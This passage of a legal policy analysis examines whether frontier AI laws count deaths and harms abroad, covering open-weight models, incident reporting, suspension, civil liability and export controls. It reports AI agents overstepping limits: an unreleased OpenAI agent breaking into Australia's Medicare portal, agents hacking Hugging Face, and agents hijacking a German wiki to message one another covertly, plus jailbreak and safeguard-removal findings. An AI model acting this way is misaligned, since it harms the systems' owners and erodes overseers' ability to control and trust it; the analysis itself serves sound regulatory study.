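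### Open-weight models and how quickly they catch up

How well a home country's safeguards protect people abroad depends heavily on how long the most dangerous capabilities remain available only in closed models, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, by finding the closed model that each open-weight model matched. It used simulated networks and 70 short tasks, which ranged from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those needing an expert with more than ten years' experience. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", one of the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.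 In similar tests of models from most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

American evaluations give broadly similar figures. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar to a closed model from February in cyber abilities and to one from December overall. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on tests of cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports an American government estimate of around four months for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

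| Open-weight model | Evaluator | Abilities tested | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several fields, overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | US government, as The Straits Times reports | Cyber | About 4 |

Despite these figures, open-weight models may not match today's best closed models within four to eight months. UK AISI warns that open-weight developers might not match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 Chrome flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

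The cyber estimates also don't measure how far open-weight models trail in helping with weapons. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%, so the gap in general scientific knowledge is very small. But the test leaves little room for better models to score higher, and it doesn't measure help with a weapon.

The safeguards that come with Chinese open-weight models are also uneven before anyone tampers with them. NIST (2025), the standards agency that includes CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for comparable American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often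 and in more detail than the American models did, though CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to The Straits Times. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, Anthropic's more closely guarded model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how its rivals' models look, but the narrow gap is also unflattering to Anthropic.

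### Where people use open-weight models

These models have spread widely. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, come from Chinese originals. That figure counts models, many of which may have hardly any users.

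American open-weight models can spread even faster. CAISI found that in the first month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded from Hugging Face less than 5% as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The gpt-oss models probably took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a law with California's computing threshold would not cover them, no matter where any victims lived.

Download totals don't show where people use a model or how many use it. One copy can serve thousands of users in several countries, and one engineer can download the same model many times. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. If the US government can't easily see who runs these models at home, a developer has little chance of knowing who runs them in Niger. Ding and Anderson mention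 one clue to the models' reach, a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

### What a developer can do before releasing the weights

The safeguards most likely to last in an open-weight model are those the developer applies before release. The developer can remove a dangerous ability from the model or decide to keep the weights private. Either choice protects people in every country, whatever the developer's reason.

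Ding and Anderson report that Tencent recently reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, that Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The three Chinese companies made these decisions after their government proposed banning exports of AI that could attack critical infrastructure. People elsewhere benefit from the weaker cyber functions even if the government cares mostly about Chinese interests.

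It is hard to tell whether other Chinese developers test for such dangers. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies. The firm found published safety results for 31 specific models, only nine of which had results by launch day. The companies may have tested more models privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

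Even if the FRONTIER Act covered a Chinese model because Americans could download it, the US government would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American offices or assets. Changing the Act's definition of harm to include deaths abroad would not solve that problem.

### Which models spillover protection covers

Safeguards built for the home country protect people abroad only if the risk at home is large enough to trigger a duty and the safeguards stay in place when someone abroad uses the model. The table shows how both conditions apply under a law that counts only domestic deaths.

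| How people abroad get the model | Does the risk at home trigger a duty? | Are people abroad protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Online, in the same version as at home | Usually | Mostly, but less reliably in some languages |
| Online, with weaker filters than at home | Usually | Partly, through refusals trained into the model |
| Online, in a version offered only abroad | Usually, if the law covers the model | Mostly, if the developer applies the same safeguards |
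| Installed on one foreign customer's closed network | Often not | Only if the developer or customer chooses |
| As open weights from a developer within the law's reach | Usually, if the model passes the computing threshold | Yes, if the developer withholds the weights or removes the ability first |
| As open weights from a developer beyond the law's reach | Not in practice | Not by this law |

Safeguards built for the home country largely protect people abroad too when the model is a public chatbot used in English. If the person planning the foreign chemical attack asked such a model for help, a harm definition that counts only domestic victims would probably protect the 200 victims about as well as one that counts victims worldwide. A large share of the ordinary use of American frontier models abroad is of this kind.

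Counting deaths abroad would help most with closed models that a developer adapts for foreign customers. It would also give the developer a reason to test its models in neglected languages and to consider places with weaker defences. It could affect whether a developer publishes an open-weight model, if the danger seemed tolerable at home but not abroad. After publication, what the developer can still prevent does not depend on where the victims are.

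## Checking which duties apply when the harm falls abroad

Deaths abroad can count for one duty in a law but not for another, because each duty has its own trigger. For an attack like the one in the foreign city, the relevant duties are to assess the risk, report the incident, suspend the model and compensate the victims. Frontier AI laws create the duties to assess and report. Powers to suspend a model are rarer, and compensation comes almost entirely from ordinary civil law.

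### Assessing risk

In California, a developer must assess a risk if it could foreseeably kill people in another country, provided courts give the word "people" its plain meaning. The duty also covers models that no customer has used. According to the text on AGORA, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. Covering unreleased models could matter a good deal, because they caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

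Europe's duty is narrower as written. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most powerful models, lists a significant impact on the Union market as an essential characteristic of such a risk. This supports the reading that a danger to public health abroad is not enough by itself to count as a systemic risk.

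The narrow wording matters little for chemical weapons, which the code covers by name, but more for dangers it doesn't name, such as help with conventional explosives like those used in the Sri Lanka attacks. A developer that thought its model might help bombers in one distant country, but not in Europe, could probably leave that risk out.

### Reporting an incident

Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. This duty does not include the words "at Union level". According to DLA Piper (2025), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the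 environment. Only the item on fundamental rights mentions the Union, so a court could infer that the other harms count wherever they occur.

The definition also has a weakness unrelated to location. It refers to an AI system, meaning a product such as a chatbot, while Article 55 regulates the developer of the model inside the product. The act also doesn't define "incident", so if an attacker poisons 200 people using answers from a chatbot that worked as designed, the developer could argue that nothing happened to the system. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but the law firm Freshfields notes that it covers only a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices and recruitment tools.

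That separate duty does have a territorial limit. The text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. If someone dies in Lagos, there is no such member state. This limit comes from the rule about who receives the report, so a reader who checked only the definition would miss it.

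For companies that have signed it, the Code of Practice removes much of the doubt about general-purpose models. The test is whether a model's involvement led to harm, directly or indirectly, so the chatbot need not have malfunctioned. Signatories have the same reporting deadlines wherever the harm occurs: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

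California's equivalent term, "critical safety incident", covers four situations. Three require actual harm: someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a death or injury results; a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm; or the developer loses control of a model and a death or injury results. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't name a place in any of the four.

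The table applies both sets of rules to events outside the United States and the EU. It assumes that both sets cover the model and that the developer has signed the EU code.

| Event abroad | Must the developer report it in California? | Must it report under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses a model's help to kill 200 people with a chemical weapon | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 10 days |
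| The same attack kills 40 people and injures nobody else | No | Yes, within 10 days |
| A model escapes its developer's control and seriously injures one person | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days |
| A thief steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| An AI agent breaks into a government website and nobody is hurt | No, unless it deceived its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Yes, within 5 days, if the breach is serious |

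California wouldn't require a report of the attack that kills 40 people even if it happened in Los Angeles. The same is true of the last two rows.

No deadline starts until a developer learns of an incident, and learning of one is harder when the attack happens in a country where the company has no staff and no contact with the police. The EU code directs signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. California has no comparable search duty, but members of the public can file reports there, and the statute doesn't require them to live in the state, so an official in the foreign city could presumably file one.

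A developer could comply fully with California's statute and the EU code while the government of the country where people died learned nothing. California's statute lets officials pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary, but only with anonymized and aggregated information. The 24-hour alert for imminent danger could be an exception, because the appropriate authority might be a foreign police force, although the statute doesn't specify this. Under the EU code, developers send reports to the AI Office and national authorities inside the Union.

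### The Medicare breach

The best-documented test of notification across borders happened in Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and asked an agent running on it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It was 18 June in California and early on 19 June in Canberra when the break-in happened.

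OpenAI later told the Australian government that the agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or login details.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August, and its security team had recorded it by the 12th during a review of billions of past agent runs. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI began the review after its agents hacked the American company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and didn't mention Medicare. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that Altman hadn't known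 about the breach, although others at the company had.

OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, about four weeks after recording the breach and nearly twelve weeks after it happened. It sent an email at 2.42 am to an address where the public can report security weaknesses. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

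A parliamentary inquiry questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 October. Both companies acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI's Kwon apologized and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company had found no breaches of Australian government systems and would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had, Pearlman reports.

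According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI's agents accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and the company informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about similar incidents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. This is the most worrying part of the case, because the only organization that knew about the harm had no clear legal duty to disclose it.

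Nobody was killed or injured in the breach, so casualty thresholds would have been irrelevant wherever the victims lived. The breach is a test case only for notification rules. Even if the agent had broken into a portal in Sacramento, California's law would probably not have required a report, because the incident caused no injury and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

Other notification rules fit the case poorly. Australia's data breach law applies to organizations that hold personal information, so it could require Services Australia to tell patients about a leak, but it doesn't require an intruder to report itself. Legislators probably assumed that intruders were criminals who would never report themselves. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report loss of control might have covered the breach, but Congress hasn't passed the bill, and the report would have gone to American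 officials.

### What OpenAI reported to the EU

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice. If the code applied to the Medicare agent and the breach was serious, OpenAI should have told the AI Office by 17 August, five days after its security team recorded the incident. But the developer's duties under Article 55 begin when a model goes on the EU market, and OpenAI hadn't released this one.

The code partly supports a broader view. It calls for signatories to manage risks during development, including before release, and it often treats several versions of a model together, even those with few or no safeguards. The duty might apply if the Medicare agent ran on a version of a model that Europeans could already use, but probably not if it ran on an entirely new model.

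OpenAI raised the same issue with the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, saying that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The EU duty is doubtful because the model was unreleased, not because Hugging Face is an American company. An internal model that attacked a hospital in Munich could raise the same question.

The Commission has confirmed an incident report in a third case. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after the company's leadership had learned of it. A Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when OpenAI filed the report, so outsiders can't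 tell whether the company met the legal requirement to report "without undue delay".

It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm. TNW argues that the code sets no obvious deadline for such an incident, because each deadline applies to a particular kind of damage or breach.

TNW calls the wiki filing the first serious incident report since the Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August. If OpenAI also told the Commission about Hugging Face or Medicare, it did so earlier or without public notice. The company may be reporting only incidents that happen in Europe. But there are other explanations, including the publicity around the wiki, and three incidents are too few to show which is right.

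The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules. This gives a developer a reason to report a foreign incident if it thinks the duty might apply, but the threat is weak if the developer is confident that its internal model falls outside the act.

### Suspending a model

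Few governments could suspend a model because of deaths in another country. California's law gives no power to suspend one. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power against imminent risks would allow the Secretary of Commerce to count victims abroad but wouldn't require it. After the chemical attack in the foreign city, the Secretary would have to decide whether more attacks were imminent and whether to disrupt an American company's business to prevent them. An official who answers to American voters might well wait for better evidence than they would after an attack in Chicago.

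Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which leaves out chemical weapons, would give the decision to a judge. The Commerce Department would have to ask for an order, and according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the bill would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. A judge may be less influenced than an official by whether the victims vote in the United States, but political reluctance at the Commerce Department could stop the case before it reached the judge.

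The EU can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only in the EU market. Even if the Commission decided that 200 deaths in a foreign city justified this, people there could keep using the model. The country where the attack happened could block access within its own borders, as Italy did with ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 over data protection. But an attacker could get around the block by using a server in another country or an open-weight model. Normally, only the developer or its home government can switch off a closed model everywhere.

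### Suing across borders

Civil liability has no casualty threshold, so even one injured person can sue, and courts don't normally refuse compensation because the victim lived abroad. A territorial limit in a frontier AI law therefore doesn't prevent the families of the 200 victims from suing the developer. They would still have to find a court that would hear the case, get evidence and prove that the developer was responsible.

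American courts often leave such cases to foreign courts. *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) concerned a plane crash in Scotland that killed six people, all Scottish. The manufacturers of the plane and its propeller were American, but the Supreme Court allowed a judge to dismiss the case so that the families could sue in Scotland. It also said that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less deference than a local plaintiff's.

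A much larger disaster was the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The plant was run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. American courts sent the victims' claims to India, where the company settled in 1989 for $470 million, or roughly $1.2 billion in today's money. At the $13 million per life used in the earlier calculations, that would cover about 100 deaths.

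European courts are more open to foreign victims. In *Owusu v. Jackson* (2005), the EU's highest court held that a court can't decline to hear a case against a defendant based in its country just because a court outside the EU would be more suitable. The families could therefore sue a French developer in France. But the French court would usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so taking the case to a better court might not get the families better law.

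The families could also sue at home and then ask a California court to enforce the judgment. California courts normally enforce foreign judgments for money if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction over the company. A federal law also lets American courts order companies to hand over evidence for a foreign lawsuit. This might help the families obtain records of an attacker's conversations with a model, which the home regulator might never have requested.

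Even in a friendly court, a developer can argue that the attacker caused the deaths. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) shows how strong this defence can be. After an Islamic State attack killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, relatives of one victim sued three American technology companies under a US anti-terrorism law. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had provided an ordinary service and hadn't knowingly given substantial help to the attack. A chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent would contribute more directly than a website that hosted propaganda, but the plaintiffs would still have to show what the developer knew.

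The law behind the *Taamneh* case is also limited by nationality, because it gives a special right to sue only to US nationals and their heirs. Most of the families in the foreign city would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability.

From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will expressly cover software, including AI. They should make some claims easier, since a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it could matter whether a company that publishes model weights to attract customers is acting commercially. If an attacker had removed the model's safeguards, the developer would have another defence, because the product that caused the harm would no longer be quite the one the developer released.

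### Criminal law and the victim's own government

Criminal law already covers the attacker well. Murder is a crime in the foreign city, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires nearly every country to punish its own nationals for using chemical weapons anywhere. If the attacker survives, some country can probably prosecute. The developer is much harder to prosecute, because serious crimes usually require knowledge or intent.

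Congress extended American hacking law in 2001 to computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communications, so the location of the Medicare portal may not have mattered. But the law's main offences require someone to gain access intentionally. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending, and nobody has shown that they intended the agent to break in.

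Australia's law has produced no prosecution so far. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no criminal investigation, and saw no need for further action at that stage. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. Government agencies have suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm that reasonable steps would have prevented. Prosecutors would not have to prove what an AI agent or its developer intended.

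On 10 November, the government also promised mandatory safety standards and a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't notify it quickly of cybersecurity incidents. The announcement followed the inquiry's early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the inquiry had asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, where they could report safety findings and incidents without waiting for the company to decide.

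The inquiry delivered its final report before its 30 November deadline, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* covered it on the 24th. The report makes 46 recommendations, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. Those for frontier developers include active risk monitoring, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation and auditing. The report also recommends that regulators be barred from using information in certain compulsory reports to penalize the company that supplied it, though they could still investigate independently. This might encourage companies to report early, before they know how much they will be blamed. None of the recommendations is law yet, and the government plans to introduce its standards in parliament in 2027.

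A rule of this kind would fill much of the gap for Australia, because harm to Australians would count as domestic and be reported to their own regulator. But Australia has unusual influence over these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main customers of large data centres planned there, and both companies were awaiting clearance for them in October. A country such as Niger has nothing similar to offer or withhold, so an AI developer that ignored a reporting law there would risk very little.

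Rich countries have gaps in their laws too. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarizes a report by British members of parliament that found ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards. They include no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, no adequate power to halt unsafe development, and insufficient safeguards for models that can't be recalled once released. If the foreign city were Manchester, the British government would have excellent technical experts in its AI Security Institute but would depend on the developer's cooperation to learn what had happened.

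### Export controls

Governments can also control which models reach people abroad before anyone dies. The US directive of 12 June 2026 barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models and led to the suspension of both. It had no casualty threshold and didn't depend on where the victims would be. The News International reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July. For nearly three weeks, an attacker in the foreign city couldn't have used either model through the normal service.

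This protection is broad but unreliable. Export controls serve the national security and foreign policy of the country imposing them, so officials can lift them when those interests change, even if the danger to people abroad stays the same. A control on foreign users also doesn't stop an attacker living in the United States from planning an attack abroad. And it takes models away from foreign hospitals and utilities that want to use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Piper Alderman notes that the Australian inquiry recorded evidence of this problem, including restrictions from close allies.

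China's autumn 2026 proposal to ban exports of AI that could attack critical infrastructure could do more to protect people abroad. If the final rule applied to open weights, it would address models that are hard to control through foreign safety laws. It would also cover releases outside China, which the country's rules on generative AI leave out. But the government hasn't said that the ban's purpose is to protect foreigners, and officials might allow exports to friendly governments or enforce it selectively. A ban limited to attacks on infrastructure also wouldn't cover help with chemical weapons.

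US export rules have traditionally had the opposite weakness, because they exempt published technology. A developer that releases a model's weights to everyone may therefore face fewer restrictions than one that sells the same model to a single foreign customer.

### What remains unregulated

The ratings below reflect the law in early December 2026 and leave out bills that haven't passed. A "clear gap" means no existing law reliably requires the developer to act. "Doubtful" means a duty or remedy may exist but depends on an unsettled reading of the law or on evidence that would be hard to get.

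| What happens | Which law might apply | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A European or Chinese developer releases a model only to customers abroad | The customer's own law and export controls, if there are any. California's law covers developers there, but the EU and Chinese rules start from the domestic market | Clear gap |
| An attack abroad kills more than 50 people and nobody at home | California's reporting duty and probably the EU code. A suspension would depend on officials' discretion or on new legislation | Doubtful |
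| An attack abroad falls below California's thresholds for casualties and damage | The EU code, for companies that have signed it. California usually requires no report | Clear gap in the United States |
| An attacker kills people abroad with a model's help | Murder and weapons laws apply to the attacker, though rarely to the developer | Covered by other law |
| Someone uses an open-weight copy to cause harm abroad | Risk assessment before release, if the law reaches the developer. Civil claims afterwards, with difficult questions about altered models | Doubtful, and a clear gap if the developer is out of reach |
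| An unreleased model breaks into a foreign system and nobody is hurt | Possibly the EU code. Australia plans a reporting duty, but most countries have announced nothing similar | Clear gap |
| A developer learns of harm abroad and doesn't tell the victim's government | California's 24-hour rule, if people are in imminent danger and the foreign government counts as an appropriate authority | Clear gap in most cases |
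| Victims abroad seek compensation from the developer | Ordinary civil law at home or in the developer's country | Doubtful |

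## Redrafting a definition so that deaths abroad count

American chemicals law has a blunter territorial limit than any frontier AI law. Section 12 of the Toxic Substances Control Act exempts a chemical from most of the act if a company makes it only for export and labels it accordingly. The exemption ends if the Environmental Protection Agency finds an unreasonable risk to health "within the United States" or to the American environment. The agency can order tests on an exported chemical, but only to find out whether it poses such a risk. Most of the act therefore wouldn't apply to an exported chemical that poisoned farm workers in Honduras but posed no such risk in the United States.

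A company that also makes the chemical for American use loses the exemption. An AI law with the same structure would cover a chatbot sold everywhere but exempt a version that the developer installed only on a foreign ministry's network. People abroad have the least spillover protection against that kind of model.

Congress treated mercury differently. It banned exports of elemental mercury starting in 2013, and the agency can grant an exemption only if the use abroad will protect health, "taking into account local, regional, and global human health and environmental impacts". The importing country must also support the exemption. So Congress can write a statute that counts harm worldwide. It had a domestic reason to do so here, because it found that mercury pollution crosses borders and that Americans are exposed mainly through contaminated fish.

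A legislature could repair a harm definition in at least five ways. The sample clauses below don't come from any bill.

### Stating that location does not matter

The most direct repair is an express sentence:

> A death, injury or loss counts toward the thresholds in this section wherever it occurs and whatever the nationality or residence of the person harmed.

All 200 deaths in the foreign city would then count. In a federal statute, the sentence would also give judges the clear sign they look for before applying a law abroad. In California, it would mostly confirm the plain meaning of "people".

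Coverage needs a sentence of its own, because a worldwide count achieves nothing if the law leaves out the model:

> This chapter applies to every frontier model that a developer based in this state trains or supplies, including a model it supplies only abroad.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, also separates the death count from the required link to the state. It would make developers liable without proof of fault for harms that include 100 deaths, with no limit on where the deaths occur. Under a separate clause, the bill applies if at least one resident suffered the harm, any of the harm occurred in the state, or the model was available there. For a public chatbot, availability alone would be enough, and all 200 deaths would count. But if the developer had supplied the model only to a foreign government, the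 bill would apply only if a resident was among the victims.

Counting deaths abroad makes testing more expensive, because a developer would have to consider more languages, more kinds of infrastructure and more armed groups. The added cost is limited, since the duty would still cover only foreseeable risks and most safeguards work everywhere once they exist.

A more serious weakness is that the sentence changes which deaths count without changing how much weight they get. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could accept that a model poses a catastrophic risk abroad, then count only American deaths when weighing that risk against the model's benefits. Another short clause would fix this:

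> An assessment that weighs benefits against harms shall count both for the same population, without regard to location.

No wording can make an official as quick to act on deaths in a distant city as on deaths in Chicago.

### Deleting the place words

In the EU, the obvious candidate for deletion is the reference to the Union market in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues propose to drop it, because they think serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society are enough of a filter alongside the definition's other conditions. A shorter definition might read:

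> "Systemic risk" means a risk that comes from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, can spread at scale along the value chain, and could seriously harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

Hacker and colleagues object that a market test is a poor fit for harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Until the EU amends the act, they would like guidelines or a new recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) to say that an impact on the market includes effects on the market's legal foundations, such as fundamental rights. They are not thinking about deaths abroad, and while their change might help a European whom a model treats unfairly, it would do little for people poisoned in another part of the world.

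The 200 deaths would probably count as harm to public health if the EU removed the market condition and also deleted "at Union level" from the duty to assess risks in Article 55. A drafter has to search the whole text for such words. Even the Future of Life Institute's bill, which counts deaths anywhere, partly defines critical infrastructure by its importance to "this State".

The deletion takes almost no drafting, although developers would have more risks to assess. The main legal objection is that the definition may have to mention the market, because the act rests partly on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which lets the EU pass laws to make its internal market work. Hacker and colleagues answer that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis but no such condition.

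This answer works for the market condition but not for the territorial limit. The Digital Services Act shows that EU legislators can do without a market test, but it requires large platforms to assess systemic risks "in the Union", so it isn't a precedent for counting harm outside Europe.

A redrafted definition can also reintroduce the territorial limit. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests ways to cover internal models that a developer has never put on the EU market. The simplest is to require a report if such a model has any foreseeable substantial impact "within the EU". This would cover an internal model that broke into a hospital in Munich, but not the Medicare breach that the article also discusses, because the harm from that breach was confined to Australia.

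LawAI needs some link to the EU, since the act otherwise covers only models on its market. But the link could be the developer instead of the harm:

> A provider with any general-purpose model on the Union market shall report serious incidents involving any of its models, wherever they occur.

LawAI recommends much the same approach for California. It would attach the reporting duty to the developer, so that the duty covers every foundation model the company builds.

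In the United States, deleting a territorial limit from a definition is weaker than adding a sentence that says deaths abroad count. If Congress only removed the word "national", a court could still presume that the statute applied only within the country.

### Counting nationals abroad

A government that won't count everyone might still count its own citizens:

> A person counts toward the threshold if the person is in this country when harmed, or is one of its nationals anywhere in the world.

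Counting Americans killed abroad is probably the easiest repair to defend to voters, but it adds the fewest deaths to the count. If Americans made up the same share of the 200 dead as they did in Mumbai, the count would be about seven, far short of the threshold.

The drawback is that after an attack, nobody knows whether a duty applies until officials have established the victims' nationalities. There would be further disputes over whether dual nationals and permanent residents count.

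Before an attack, the redraft hardly changes anything, because an engineer testing a model can't predict the victims' nationalities. It could matter if a developer knew that a model might help people attack embassies, but a safeguard against such attacks would also protect everyone nearby.

A better way to use nationality would be to adapt the Future of Life Institute's bill, which applies if at least one victim is a resident and then counts every victim. Judging by deaths alone, a federal law that did the same for American nationals, with a threshold of 50, would count the Mumbai and Sri Lanka attacks in full, because Americans died in both, but not the Moscow attack. That is a large improvement on requiring 51 American victims, although whether the law applied could depend on whether a single American tourist was among the victims.

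### Replacing the count with capabilities or events

A law can avoid the question of whose deaths count by using a trigger that isn't a number of deaths. For preventive duties, the trigger could be what a model can do:

> A developer shall assess and reduce the risk from any model that can give a person substantial help in making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

For reporting, it could be something the developer can observe:

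> A developer shall report, whether or not harm results, (a) theft of a model's weights; (b) a model's escape from its developer's controls; (c) a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own; and (d) evidence that a user obtained substantial help with such a weapon.

California may soon move in this direction. Executive Order N-9-26 requires a state agency to recommend changes to existing law, including a broader definition of the incidents that developers report. LawAI proposes to make several kinds of event reportable as soon as they occur: interference with the weights of an unreleased model, a model's evasion of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure. It prefers these to the current test of whether a model's deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, because it thinks a developer can't judge that with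 confidence.

None of those events covers a person who poisons a city using a chatbot's recipe. LawAI's proposal would cover the 200 deaths because it also makes any death reportable if a model materially contributed to it through a chemical weapon or another listed cause. This provision still counts victims, with a threshold of one instead of 51, and it relies on courts to read "any death" as including deaths abroad. Item (d) in the sample clause does not depend on that reading. It could also lead to a report before the attack if the developer noticed the conversation in time.

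More reports mean more work for developers and officials, and many will be false alarms. LawAI would add near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Safety engineers value these, but companies may not want to report them to an agency that can impose fines. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because fear of a penalty discourages candid reports. They suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers.

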